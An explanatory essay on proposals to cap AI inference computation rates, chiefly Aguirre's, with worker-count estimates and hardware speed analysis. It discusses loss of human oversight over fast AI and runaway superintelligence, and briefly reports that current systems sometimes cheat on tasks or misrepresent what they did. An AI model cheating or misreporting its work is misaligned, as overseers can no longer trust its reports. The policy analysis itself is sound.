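# Caps on inference computation rate as a limit on the speed and scale of AI agents

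## What the proposal says and where it came from

A cap on inference computation rate limits the number of arithmetic operations per second that one AI system may perform while it runs. Some proposals to prevent uncontrollable AI combine this cap with a more familiar limit on the total computation that developers may put into a model. The most developed version comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. He would limit any one system to 10^20 operations per second, and the total computation behind any output to 10^27 operations.

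The leading AI models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a very large number of additions and multiplications using stored numbers called weights. A model can have trillions of weights. One addition or multiplication of two numbers in a computer's approximate decimal format is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measure an amount of computation and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure its rate, much as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. A petaFLOP is 10^15 operations and a yottaFLOP is 10^24.

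Developers first train a model and then run it. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network data, scores its output and adjusts the weights to raise the score. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to estimates cited in *Close the Gates* (Aguirre 2024). Inference is running the trained model to get outputs. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that are on average somewhat shorter than a word. It writes one token at a time, and each takes another round of computation, about 560 trillion FLOP for the original GPT-4 if a leaked figure is right.

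An AI agent is a system that takes actions itself, such as searching the web, running programs or editing files, rather than only giving its user information. It works by running inference in a loop. The model writes tokens, ordinary software carries out the action they describe, and the result becomes new input. Many recent models also write long stretches of reasoning before they answer or act. The FLOP/s available to an agent therefore limit how much it can think and do in an hour, whether its operator uses them for one fast copy, many slower copies or longer reasoning.

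### From 10 petaFLOP/s to 10^20 FLOP/s

The first version of *Close the Gates* dates from November 2023, and Aguirre has changed its numbers a good deal since. The essay argues against building general-purpose AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. In that first version, Aguirre proposed a global cap of N yottaFLOP on the total computation that goes into a neural network and a second cap of M petaFLOP/s on the rate of computation used to run it, without giving values for N or M. The only figure for the rate is in a footnote, where he reassures owners of ordinary computers that a top consumer graphics card of the time, at 330 teraFLOP/s (330 trillion operations per second), would run at about one-thirtieth of a 10 petaFLOP/s cutoff.

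That figure does not look arbitrary. Aguirre estimated, very roughly, that a model like GPT-4 needs 1 to 10 petaFLOP/s to process text as fast as a person does, so a cap at 10 petaFLOP/s would have kept such a model at about human pace.

He also suggested imposing the limit by requiring any system whose computation exceeded some threshold to leave a minimum time between each computation and the next. Small models could still run as fast as their owners liked. With a minimum of a tenth of a second between tokens, for example, no line of thought in a large model could exceed ten tokens per second, however many chips its operator bought. A cap in FLOP/s instead limits the total rate of computation, so the speed it allows depends on how much computation each token takes. The September 2024 revision kept the waiting time as the more precise method and added a cruder one to start with, which was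 to limit how many chips may communicate with each other at high bandwidth.

The current numbers date from March 2025, when Aguirre published a much expanded version of the essay on its own website. The policy chapter of Keep the Future Human, *How to not build AGI*, proposes that countries hosting AI systems impose a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation going into any model output, and a hard limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate at which a system computes its outputs. Aguirre calls both starting values, to be adjusted as appropriate.

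| Version | Limit on total computation | Limit on inference rate | The rate in Nvidia H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Open (10^25 FLOP in a comparison) | Open (10^16 FLOP/s in a comparison) | About 10 |
| September 2024 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^16 FLOP/s | About 10 |
| March 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | About 100,000 |

Between the last two versions, the cap on total computation rose tenfold and the cap on its rate rose ten-thousandfold. Aguirre does not derive the new rate in the policy chapter, but elsewhere in the 2025 text he estimates that reasoning models, which had appeared in the meantime, need hundreds or thousands of times more FLOP/s to match human performance. His example is OpenAI's o3, which probably used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each question of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that a competent person solves in perhaps 10 to 100 seconds. Dividing the computation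 by the time gives roughly 10^20 FLOP/s, which matches the cap. If the number did come from this estimate (he does not say so), both versions of the cap follow the principle that a system should not outpace a person, applied first to a model that simply writes text and then to one that does far more computation before it answers.

The scope of the cap also changed. In 2023 the limit applied to "a given neural network", and Aguirre admitted that enough networks, correctly connected, might together produce the superhuman system the limit was supposed to prevent. The 2025 limit applies to an AI system, which he takes to include connected networks and the other software around them. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* he defines the rate as the computation used to produce the next output divided by the time between that output and the one before. For one network running steadily, this is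 roughly the speed of the chip cluster running it. The total counts all the computation that fed into an output, including training, and he traces it through what he calls a compute causal graph.

### How large the limit is

In a footnote to the policy chapter, Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, the Nvidia data-center chip that was common in early 2025. That implies 10^15 FLOP/s per chip in his standard 16-bit number format, so reaching the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would take about 100,000 H100s. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one calculation every five seconds without a break, they would need about two thousand years to do what a system at the cap may do in one second.

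The same footnote equates 10^18 FLOP/s with only about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, worth about $5 million. By that figure, the cap would fall to 10,000 chips, worth about half a billion dollars. A tenfold gain in one chip generation is suspiciously large, and the H100 and B200 figures may well count operations in different number formats, so the H100 figure is safer for the running example.

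A cluster running at the rate cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would reach the total cap of 10^27 operations in ten million seconds, or a little under four months. A facility at the rate cap is therefore about the size needed to train a model up to the total cap in a single long run. According to Keep the Future Human, no one had yet trained a model with 10^27 FLOP as of March 2025.

Developers would have to report the computation used to train and operate any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, which are one hundredth of the caps. They would at first submit documented good-faith estimates every quarter, and eventually attach cryptographically attested figures to each output. Clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would also need regular permission from a remote party, the governor, to keep computing. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre puts models above either cap in the highest of five risk tiers, and would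 prohibit training and deploying them until an international agreement lifts the cap.

The rate cap would come late in his timetable. The US government would first ask companies to stop training runs that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, which would not cover inference. Within about a year it would require companies to register large training runs, and chip makers to build in the permission system. The United States, China and the other countries that can manufacture advanced chips would then negotiate a treaty and set up an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Computation limits would become legally binding in the member countries only after that. The agency could lower them to make up for better algorithms, or raise them if someone offered safety guarantees it found convincing.

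### Why limit speed at all

The rationale Aguirre gives beneath the two caps covers only total computation, which he treats as a measurable proxy for capability and risk. His case for limiting speed has to be pieced together from the chapters on control. He starts by asking the reader to imagine running a large company. A chief executive cannot follow everything that happens there, but with the right people in the right posts can still understand the big picture and make decisions. If everyone else in the company worked at a hundred times the executive's speed, the executive could no longer keep up, even if the staff were no cleverer and no less loyal.

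Aguirre expects competition to make this worse. A chief executive whose rivals use AI to decide faster, or a commander whose enemy does, will come under pressure to delegate. The AI's advice will repeatedly prove good, and eventually the human will do no more than click "yes, go ahead". Speeding up AI systems also requires no scientific advance, since they run faster with more computing power, which Aguirre lists among their advantages over human workers.

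The argument relies mostly on the company analogy. In Aguirre's account, an executive can more or less manage a large organisation of people working at ordinary speed, so control fails because of the ratio between the speeds of the overseer and the overseen, not because of size alone. A cap in FLOP/s limits the chips but does not directly limit this ratio, so an operator under the cap may still choose to run one copy very fast.

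Another possible reply is that people need not keep up themselves, because slower and more trusted AI systems might supervise the fast ones. Aguirre answers a similar idea, the plan of some AI companies to have each generation of AI help align the next. He compares it to a fern that wins over a first-grader, who writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each handover may seem to work, but in the end General Motors still does not do what the fern wants. The comparison is aimed at systems vastly more capable than people, so it is a weaker objection to AI supervisors that match the supervised system in ability and only have to match its speed. Aguirre also cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from control theory that a controller needs roughly as many knobs and dials as the controlled system has degrees of freedom. He grants that results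 of this kind are less thorough and less vetted than proofs in pure mathematics.

By 2025, computation at inference also mattered because it could make a system more capable as well as faster. Aguirre points to GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions on which human experts average 70%. GPT-4o, which answered without extended reasoning, scored 56%, while o1 and o3, which reason at length first, scored 78% and 88%. The models' training also differs, so the gap does not isolate the effect of longer reasoning, but it is enough to show that a limit on training alone leaves developers another way to make a system more capable.

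### What the caps are meant to stop

Aguirre uses "full AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and "superintelligence" for anything beyond that. He expects full AGI to lead to superintelligence, because an AGI could design better versions of itself, including their software and chips, and its owners would have strong commercial reasons to let it. The caps target this runaway process. Keep the Future Human separates developments that governments must prohibit, chiefly the runaway to superintelligence, from those they must manage, and Aguirre wants the definitions of anything prohibited to be as precise as possible. A number of operations is easier to define precisely than "dangerously capable".

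He also gives practical reasons for choosing computation. Software crosses borders easily and costs almost nothing to copy, whereas advanced chips are scarce and expensive, and their supply chain is very narrow. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch them, and one manufacturer, TSMC, produces the vast majority. A few large companies could therefore do most of the verification.

He claims much less about AGI itself. He calls a limit on computation "a somewhat blunt tool", because computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Unless the limit is "quite low", he thinks it is unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt a society or a civilisation. A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s is not low in that sense, since it is at least ten thousand times his own estimate of the rate a GPT-4-class model needs to work at human pace. Even for superintelligence, he says only that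 the two caps can "likely" prevent a runaway, and that they might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems.

Aguirre relies on rules other than the caps to restrain AGI. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, so they would answer for harm even if nobody proved fault. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Licensing would follow, and developers could get a licence only by showing a regulator that a system is safe. Computation has a minor role in these rules, because a developer could avoid the strict regime by staying under a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps. On Aguirre's own account, someone who thinks that AGI well short of superintelligence is already the main danger should rely more on these rules than on the rate cap.

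### What other proposals limit, and what the law limited

Other plans with the same aim do not limit inference rates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, drafted a treaty that restricts training instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's total, and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP. People could go on using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose this approach partly because they think controls on inference "would require more invasive measures", and they argue that governments should stop before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run. If such a model already exists, they accept that governments must control inference too.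 They also concede that reasoning models, which gain ability from computation at inference, may be weakening the premise that progress depends on large training runs. Their treaty would move any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities, a threshold close to the ten or so chips of Aguirre's first illustration. Inspectors there would check what the chips are doing, not how fast. At the price they quote, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the hardware for one system at Aguirre's present cap would cost around $3 billion. The draft also prohibits research that leads toward superintelligence, whereas other schemes might limit the computation spent on research.

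As Keep the Future Human describes them in March 2025, neither President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI nor the European Union's AI Act limits how many operations per second a system may use while it runs. The order, which had been rescinded by then, required developers to register models above 10^26 FLOP but set no ceiling on training. The AI Act sorts systems by risk, prohibits some uses and regulates others. Aguirre faults it for not treating superintelligence as an unacceptable risk and for covering only what companies deploy in the EU. MIRI's draft had no legal force. When Scher and colleagues presented it at a conference in 2026, with the training thresholds unchanged, they wrote that the political will to adopt it did not yet exist.

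## How many human-speed workers a given rate supports

A rate of 10^20 FLOP/s is hard to judge as a bare number. It is easier to judge as a number of workers, where a worker is one copy of a model that thinks about as fast as a person does. That number depends on how many operations the model needs to write one token and on how many tokens per second count as a person's pace. Multiplying the two gives the human-speed equivalent, the inference computation it takes to match one person, and dividing the cap by it gives the number of workers:

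workers = cap / (FLOP per token × tokens per second at human pace)

If a model needs 10^12 FLOP per token and a person thinks at 10 tokens per second, one human-speed worker takes 10^13 FLOP/s, and a system running at 10^20 FLOP/s could support ten million of them. People have used very different inputs for this calculation, so for the same cap their estimates imply anything from one worker to tens of millions.

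### Operations per token

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and running it takes a million multiplications and about a million additions. To write one token, the model goes through its layers once, so it does about two operations per weight. The model also relates the new token to the text before it, which takes more work as the text gets longer, but twice the number of weights is close enough for a rough count of the operations per token.

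Only the weights that process a token count toward the computation it needs. In a dense model, every weight does. Many large models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, in which much of the network is divided into blocks called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. GPT-4 appears to be one of these models. Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023) described it as having more than a trillion weights and using only some of them for any one token, and the details of the article soon leaked. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), the model has about 1.8 trillion weights, including 16 experts of about 111 billion each, and two experts handle each token. According to the leaked text, every token also uses about 55 billion other weights, which brings the active total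 to roughly 280 billion. OpenAI had not confirmed any of this when The Decoder reported it.

### A slip by a factor of a thousand

The figure of 560 trillion FLOP per GPT-4 token comes from the same leaked text. In 2023, Aguirre multiplied it by 7 tokens per second, the pace he thought a model needs to keep up with human thought. He gave the result as about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s per person, but the product is closer to 4 × 10^15.

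The 560 teraFLOP figure is almost certainly a slip, because twice 280 billion is 560 billion, or 560 gigaFLOP, which is a thousand times less. The leaked text also gives 3,700 teraFLOP for a hypothetical dense GPT-4 that uses all 1.8 trillion weights for each token. That is too high by the same factor, so the writer seems to have used the wrong prefix.

GPT-4's training computation offers another check. The Decoder reports that the model was trained on about 13 trillion tokens. For each token, training runs the network forwards and then works backwards through it to find how to change each weight, which together takes about three times the computation of the forward run alone. At 560 gigaFLOP per forward run, the total is 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the estimate of 2 × 10^25 that Aguirre cites. At 560 teraFLOP, it would be 2.2 × 10^28, more than twenty times his proposed cap on total computation.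 The training estimate may draw on the same leak, so the match does not prove that the leak is accurate, but it does show that "giga" is the prefix that fits the other numbers.

The slip changes the number of workers a thousandfold:

| Cost of one token | One person's pace (7 tokens/s) | Workers at 10^16 FLOP/s | Workers at 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 teraFLOP, as leaked | 3.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 2 or 3 | About 25,000 |
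| 560 gigaFLOP, corrected | 3.9 × 10^12 FLOP/s | About 2,500 | About 25 million |

The 10 petaFLOP/s cutoff in the first version of the essay would therefore have allowed about 2,500 copies of a GPT-4-class model to run, each at about one person's pace. Even the consumer graphics card that Aguirre mentioned to reassure ordinary owners could in theory do enough arithmetic for about 80 copies, though a model of that size would not fit in its memory.

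Aguirre had another reason for his range, which the slip does not affect. According to the same leak, GPT-4 runs on clusters of 128 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. At about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, they total about 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. But such a cluster can answer many people at once. The model needs many chips only because its weights do not fit on one. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026) gives the example of one model on one cluster that holds conversations for a hundred different virtual friends. At 560 gigaFLOP per token, 128 A100s could in theory do enough arithmetic to serve nearly 10,000 people at 7 tokens per second each.

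At the opposite extreme, Aguirre's 2025 example of OpenAI's o3 implies about 10^20 FLOP/s per person, so a system at the cap would support a single worker. That rate looks far too high, because at GPT-4's corrected computation per token, the computation he attributes to o3 would produce roughly 2 to 18 billion tokens on each puzzle, the length of thousands of books. Either o3 used much more computation per token than GPT-4, or the estimate is too high, perhaps for the same reason as before. If the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s is based on this estimate, it is probably much looser than the principle of human pace requires.

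### A person's pace

Seven tokens per second is a fairly safe choice. Patel and Wong assumed that an average person reads about 250 words per minute and converted that to 8.33 tokens per second, which implies two tokens per word. The more usual ratio of four tokens to three words would give under 6 tokens per second. Some people read 1,000 words per minute, and at two tokens per word a model would have to write about 33 tokens per second to keep up with them.

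*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an October 2025 article by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, bases its estimate on the speed of human thought, because people think much more than they speak or write. At 380 words per minute, a person gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 8.3 tokens per second. Words per minute is an imprecise measure of thinking speed, since much thought does not happen in words. Still, the usual choices of speed change the number of workers by less than a factor of two, which is very small compared with the other uncertainties.

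### Starting from what chips produce

One can also estimate the number of workers from the rate at which real chips generate tokens, without using the computation per token. The cap of 10^20 FLOP/s corresponds to about 100,000 H100s. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) consider a data center with 100,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and assume that each chip generates 2,000 tokens per second. For comparison, they cite a reported figure of about 14,800 tokens per second for each eight-chip server run by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, or 1,850 per chip.

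The whole data center then generates 2 × 10^8 tokens per second. If a person thinks at 7 tokens per second, that is enough for about 29 million streams of text at human speed.

This is close to the 25 million from the corrected GPT-4 figure, but the agreement is partly luck. A chip that can perform 10^15 FLOP/s and writes 2,000 tokens per second can use at most 5 × 10^11 operations per token, and only if it works at its full rated speed. Chips that serve models rarely come near that speed. Epoch AI assumes that they achieve 5% to 30% of it, which would leave roughly 25 to 150 gigaFLOP per token. The model behind the 29 million streams is therefore probably several times smaller than GPT-4, but the GPT-4 calculation assumes perfect use of the chips, and these two differences happen to cancel.

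The figure of 29 million is also closer to a maximum than to the number an operator would get. Cankaya and colleagues wanted an upper limit on how much data an inspection scheme would have to store, so they assumed that every chip generates output at full capacity all the time. The DeepSeek figure covers only the servers that generate output, and an operator needs other chips to process the input. Agents take in a lot of input, since it includes every file they open and every search result.

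OpenAI's actual output per chip was much lower. Epoch AI estimates that in autumn 2025 the company had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference and that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. That comes to around 460 tokens per second per chip, less than a quarter of 2,000 tokens per second. At that rate, 100,000 chips would support between six and seven million streams.

### Tokens per workday

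The number of streams running at human thinking speed is a poor measure of work if a model needs many more tokens than a person to do the same job. Another method instead uses the number of tokens a model needs for a job that takes a person a day. Dividing the number of tokens a company can generate each day by that figure gives the equivalent number of human workers.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use this method to estimate how many automated researchers one company could run. They put OpenAI's capacity at about 10^13 tokens a day. They take a day's work to be 5 × 10^5 tokens, the average that models wrote in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. Dividing capacity by tokens per worker gives 20 million researchers. They allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, which gives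 a range of 2 million to 200 million.

The 5 × 10^5 figure is the weak point because it averages what the models wrote in the time, whether or not they finished what a researcher would have finished. Chan and colleagues also assume that AI as good as an expert will need about as much computation to run as today's systems, which nobody knows yet. If such a system needs ten times the computation for a day's work, the 20 million falls to 2 million, the bottom of their range.

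A year earlier, Epoch AI made a lower estimate of about 7 million digital workers for OpenAI, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. OpenAI's inference chips perform about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably has between 50 and 300 billion active weights, so each token takes 100 to 600 gigaFLOP, and the chips can write between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, about four billion ChatGPT messages a day at four thousand tokens each, plus a quarter more for customers who connect their own software to the model, come to 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two estimates gives a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

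Dividing this by the 240,000 tokens of a day's human thinking gives 80 million workers. Epoch AI did not want to assume that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a human one, so its article also looks at software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do by themselves. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and a million tokens. An eight-hour day of work then takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which reduces the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. The 7 million is a compromise between the two approaches, and the wide interval better reflects how uncertain the estimate is.

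*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an estimate on the personal website 01.me, assumes that each worker uses even more tokens, at 57.6 million output tokens per month of 160 working hours. That is 100 tokens per second, about fourteen times Aguirre's rate. It also assumes that commercial services run at half capacity because they need a reserve for busy hours. It estimates that the whole world could support 6.8 million digital employees in early 2026, fewer than Epoch AI had estimated for one company a few months before.

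Applying these assumptions to the same hardware makes them easier to compare. The 100,000 chips in the example above, writing 2 × 10^8 tokens per second around the clock, produce 1.7 × 10^13 tokens a day:

| What counts as a day's work | Tokens per workday | Workdays done per day by 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hours at 7 tokens per second | 200,000 | 86 million |
| Eight hours of thinking at 380 words per minute | 240,000 | 72 million |
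| Average output on AI research tasks | 500,000 | 35 million |
| Eight hours at 100 tokens per second | 2.9 million | 6 million |
| GPT-5 on software tasks | 0.8 to 8 million | 2 to 22 million |

The top row exceeds the 29 million streams because a stream works 24 hours a day and a person works eight. All five results would be about a quarter as large at the output Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's chips.

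The 10^25 operations that OpenAI's whole inference fleet performs in a day average about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, close to the limit Aguirre proposes for one system. Counting operations performed, a system at the cap supports about 6 million workers. If regulators measured the chips' rated speed instead, the fleet would be at nearly five times the cap, and a system at the cap would support about 1.5 million workers.

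*Compute as People*, a blog post by caseymilkweed, gives a much lower estimate based on token prices. On tasks that models could already solve, it equates an hour of expert labor with about half an hour on one H100, so 100,000 H100s do the work of 200,000 people at any moment. The calculation converts the price that customers pay per token into chip time, which counts any profit as computation, so the real number of workers should be higher. Profit probably doesn't account for the whole gap between this estimate and the higher ones, though, because the calculation also counts the tokens that the model reads.

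### Comparison with the brain

Some older estimates divide the available computation by the computing power of a human brain, without considering the AI model. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, a system at the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s is equivalent to 100,000 people. Epoch AI gets around the same number for OpenAI's fleet using this method. The article describes this as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only 70 times larger.

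Aguirre estimates that the brain performs between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s, which would reduce the number of human-speed workers to between 10,000 and 100,000. In 2023 he found it interesting that this range matched his estimate for GPT-4. With the unit prefix in that estimate corrected, GPT-4 running at human pace needs several hundred to a few thousand times less computation than a brain, so the two estimates no longer match.

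The brain figure is very uncertain, as Epoch AI acknowledges. It measures how many brains' worth of raw processing the chips contain, which equals the number of workers only if an AI system needs as many operations as a brain to do the same job. Direct observations of how much computation language models use to do a job seem a better guide. Anyone who doubts that models do a person's work with so little computation may still prefer the brain figure as a cautious lower estimate. Even 100,000 workers would be about ten times as many people as Epoch AI thinks all the leading AI companies employ together.

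### What the number of workers hides

All these counts apply only to work that the AI model can do. People can do many tasks that current AI fails at however much computation it uses, so hardware for 7 million digital workers would not let OpenAI do the jobs of 7 million employees. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might affect economic growth, separately tracks the share of tasks that AI can perform and the number of digital workers available for each of those tasks. Dividing a cap by the human-speed equivalent gives only the number of workers. A system at the cap could therefore become far more consequential with the same number of workers if a better AI model lets it do more kinds of work.

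Failed attempts reduce the number of workers that a given rate supports. If a model succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a task, and its operator can recognise a success without effort, the operator needs 1/p attempts on average, so the effective number of workers is p times the nominal one. At a 25% success rate, 20 million workers become 5 million. In practice, checking takes effort, and when people do it, they become the limit instead of the chips. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, which makes successes harder to recognise. They add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, though these may take the researchers hours or days.

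The ratio of machine tokens to human tokens also varies by task. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would need, when human tokens are estimated from thinking speed. An agent that explores a large body of code and repeatedly tries changes and reads the error messages may use many times more tokens than a person. A regulator who wanted to express a cap as a number of workers would therefore have to specify the kind of work.

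A worker in this sense does not correspond to a particular system in a data center. Shiller finds problems with counting either individual AI systems or the computation they perform. Individual systems are hard to tell apart when a model can move between machines or run in many copies, and the amount of computation depends heavily on how busy the chips are. His projections assume that an artificial researcher would work without breaks and faster than a person, getting through ten years of subjective time in each calendar year. One such researcher would count as ten human-speed workers running around the clock, or thirty working eight hours a day.

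A large workforce may also accomplish much less than its size implies. Chan and colleagues point out that additional researchers may duplicate each other's work or struggle to divide up the most valuable problems, and that many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one. Economists have models of how research output grows with the number of researchers, but they have tested them only against growth of a few percent a year. Nobody has data on what happens when a company with a few thousand researchers adds 20 million.

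## Trading speed, copies and reasoning depth within a fixed rate

The worker counts above assume that every copy of a model runs at about a person's pace, but an operator is free to run fewer copies faster. A rate cap limits only a product:

copies × serial speed × FLOP per token ≤ cap

Serial speed is the number of tokens per second that one copy writes on one line of thought. If a model needs 560 gigaFLOP per token, the corrected figure for GPT-4, a system running at 10^20 FLOP/s can write about 180 million tokens per second. The operator decides how to divide those tokens among copies. This estimate leaves out the computation needed to read text, so a real system would write fewer tokens.

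Reasoning depth, the number of tokens a model writes before it answers or acts, does not appear in the formula at all. It affects the wait:

time to answer = reasoning depth / serial speed

Deeper reasoning also means fewer answers. At 10,000 tokens each, the system can finish 18,000 answers per second, and at a million tokens each it can finish 180. Here is the same budget spent in three ways:

| Use of the cap | Speed of each copy | Copies | Reasoning depth | Time to answer |
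|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many slow copies on separate jobs | 7 tokens/s | 25 million | 10,000 tokens | 24 minutes |
| Fewer, faster copies on separate jobs | 1,000 tokens/s | 180,000 | 10,000 tokens | 10 seconds |
| Many attempts at one hard problem | 100 tokens/s | 1.8 million | 1 million tokens | 2.8 hours |

The last row is a form of search. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A model that solves a problem once in a million tries would have about an 83% chance of solving it at least once in 1.8 million attempts. The operator still has to find the successful attempt, which is easy if a program can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof in a formal language. The true chance is probably lower because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

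### What limits the speed of one copy

Before a chip can do arithmetic with a model's weights, it has to read them from memory. When it writes for only one user, the reading takes much longer than the arithmetic. Ali, an engineer at Citigroup, and two co-authors express this as a lower bound in *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid 2026). The time per token is at least the larger of these two:

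bytes to read / memory bandwidth

2 × number of weights × batch size / peak FLOP/s

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can read per second, and batch size is the number of texts it extends at the same time. For example, a single H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so it takes 21 milliseconds to read the weights of a model with 70 billion one-byte weights. It must read them all for each token, so a single user, with a batch size of one, gets at most 48 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token takes only about 0.14 milliseconds, which leaves more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused. A cap in FLOP/s therefore limits arithmetic, the resource that a single fast copy uses least.

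Operators avoid this waste by batching, in which the chip reads a weight once and uses it for many users' texts before reading the next. In the example, arithmetic would become the bottleneck only at a batch of about 150. But each user also has a cache of intermediate results for the text so far, which the chip must reread for every token. For a model of this size, Ali and colleagues put the cache at about 160 kilobytes per token of text, or 1.6 gigabytes for a text of 10,000 tokens.

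Suppose an operator spreads the model over two H100s and communication between them takes no time. A lone user with a text of that length gets about 94 tokens per second. If 32 such users share the chips, each gets about 55, for a total of nearly 1,800. Serving one user instead of 32 thus makes that user's copy 1.7 times faster but cuts total output by about 95%. On ordinary chips, the speed a customer gets is partly a business decision, since the operator can always serve fewer people at once.

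Splitting a model over more chips adds memory bandwidth, but the chips must then exchange intermediate results for each token. If a model has 100 layers and its chips exchange results twice per layer, taking five microseconds each time, every token takes at least a millisecond however fast the memory is. That limits one copy to 1,000 tokens per second. Chip makers have therefore worked on the connections between chips as well as on memory, and Nvidia now sells a rack in which 72 chips share one fast network.

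Speculative decoding uses software to get around part of the memory limit. A small, fast model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, so it reads its weights once for several tokens. If the small model predicts eight tokens and the large one accepts four, the large model advances at least four tokens in about the time it would take to generate one. Because it does the arithmetic for all eight, it uses up to twice as many operations per token kept. Under a cap in FLOP/s, this extra arithmetic matters little to anyone who wants a fast copy, since a single copy uses so little arithmetic.

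### How fast single copies run

Some companies build chips that hold the weights in on-chip memory, which is much faster to read but holds much less. Cerebras makes a processor from a whole wafer of silicon, about 21 centimetres square. Its WSE-3 holds 44 gigabytes and reads them at 21 petabytes per second, roughly 6,000 times the bandwidth of an H100. Groq's first chip holds only 230 megabytes, so running a model with 70 billion weights takes hundreds of them. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's design and uses it in a companion processor that generates output tokens while ordinary chips process the input. Ordinary chips suit this work because they can process all the input tokens at once, reusing each weight many times.

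Ali and colleagues collected published speeds for a single user from vendors and from independent testers such as Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI services:

| Model | Hardware | Tokens per second for one user | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of about 70 billion weights | Ordinary AI chips (GPUs), commercial services | 30 to 200 | Independent |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion weights | 16 SambaNova SN40L | 198 | Vendor |
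| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | Groq, first generation | 284 | Independent |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | Cerebras CS-3 | 969 | Vendor |
| Kimi K2.6, about 1 trillion weights | Cerebras CS-3 | About 1,000 | Independent |
| Llama 4 Scout | Cerebras CS-3 | More than 2,600 | Independent |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion weights | Cerebras CS-4 | More than 4,400 | Vendor |

The numbers are not strictly comparable, because the testers used different settings and the vendors had an interest in the result. In the same collection, a Llama model with 8 billion weights runs more slowly on the CS-3 than one with 70 billion, which makes sense only if the two tests used different software. Still, one copy of a very large model can write about 1,000 tokens per second, roughly 140 times the human pace of 7.

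An agent speeds up by less than 140 times as a result, because it also waits for its tools. Suppose each step consists of writing 1,000 tokens and then running a program for five seconds. At 50 tokens per second a step takes 25 seconds, and at 1,000 tokens per second it takes 6. A twentyfold increase in serial speed makes the agent about four times faster, and no chip could bring the step below five seconds.

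Failures can also use up some of the gain. If an agent has to start again whenever one of its steps fails, and 2% of steps do, a 20-step job takes about one and a half times the work. Ali and colleagues say this erases the advantage of a chip that writes twice as fast as a reliable one. By their formula, that is true only if tools take more than about a third of the time on the slower chip, but the point holds for long jobs, since a 100-step job would take more than seven times the work. Agents that save their progress after each step avoid nearly all of this extra work.

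### Why the cap is not a speed limit

One copy that writes 1,000 tokens per second at 560 gigaFLOP per token performs 5.6 × 10^14 operations per second, less than a hundred-thousandth of the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. To reach the cap alone, it would have to write 180 million tokens per second, far more than any hardware in the table can produce.

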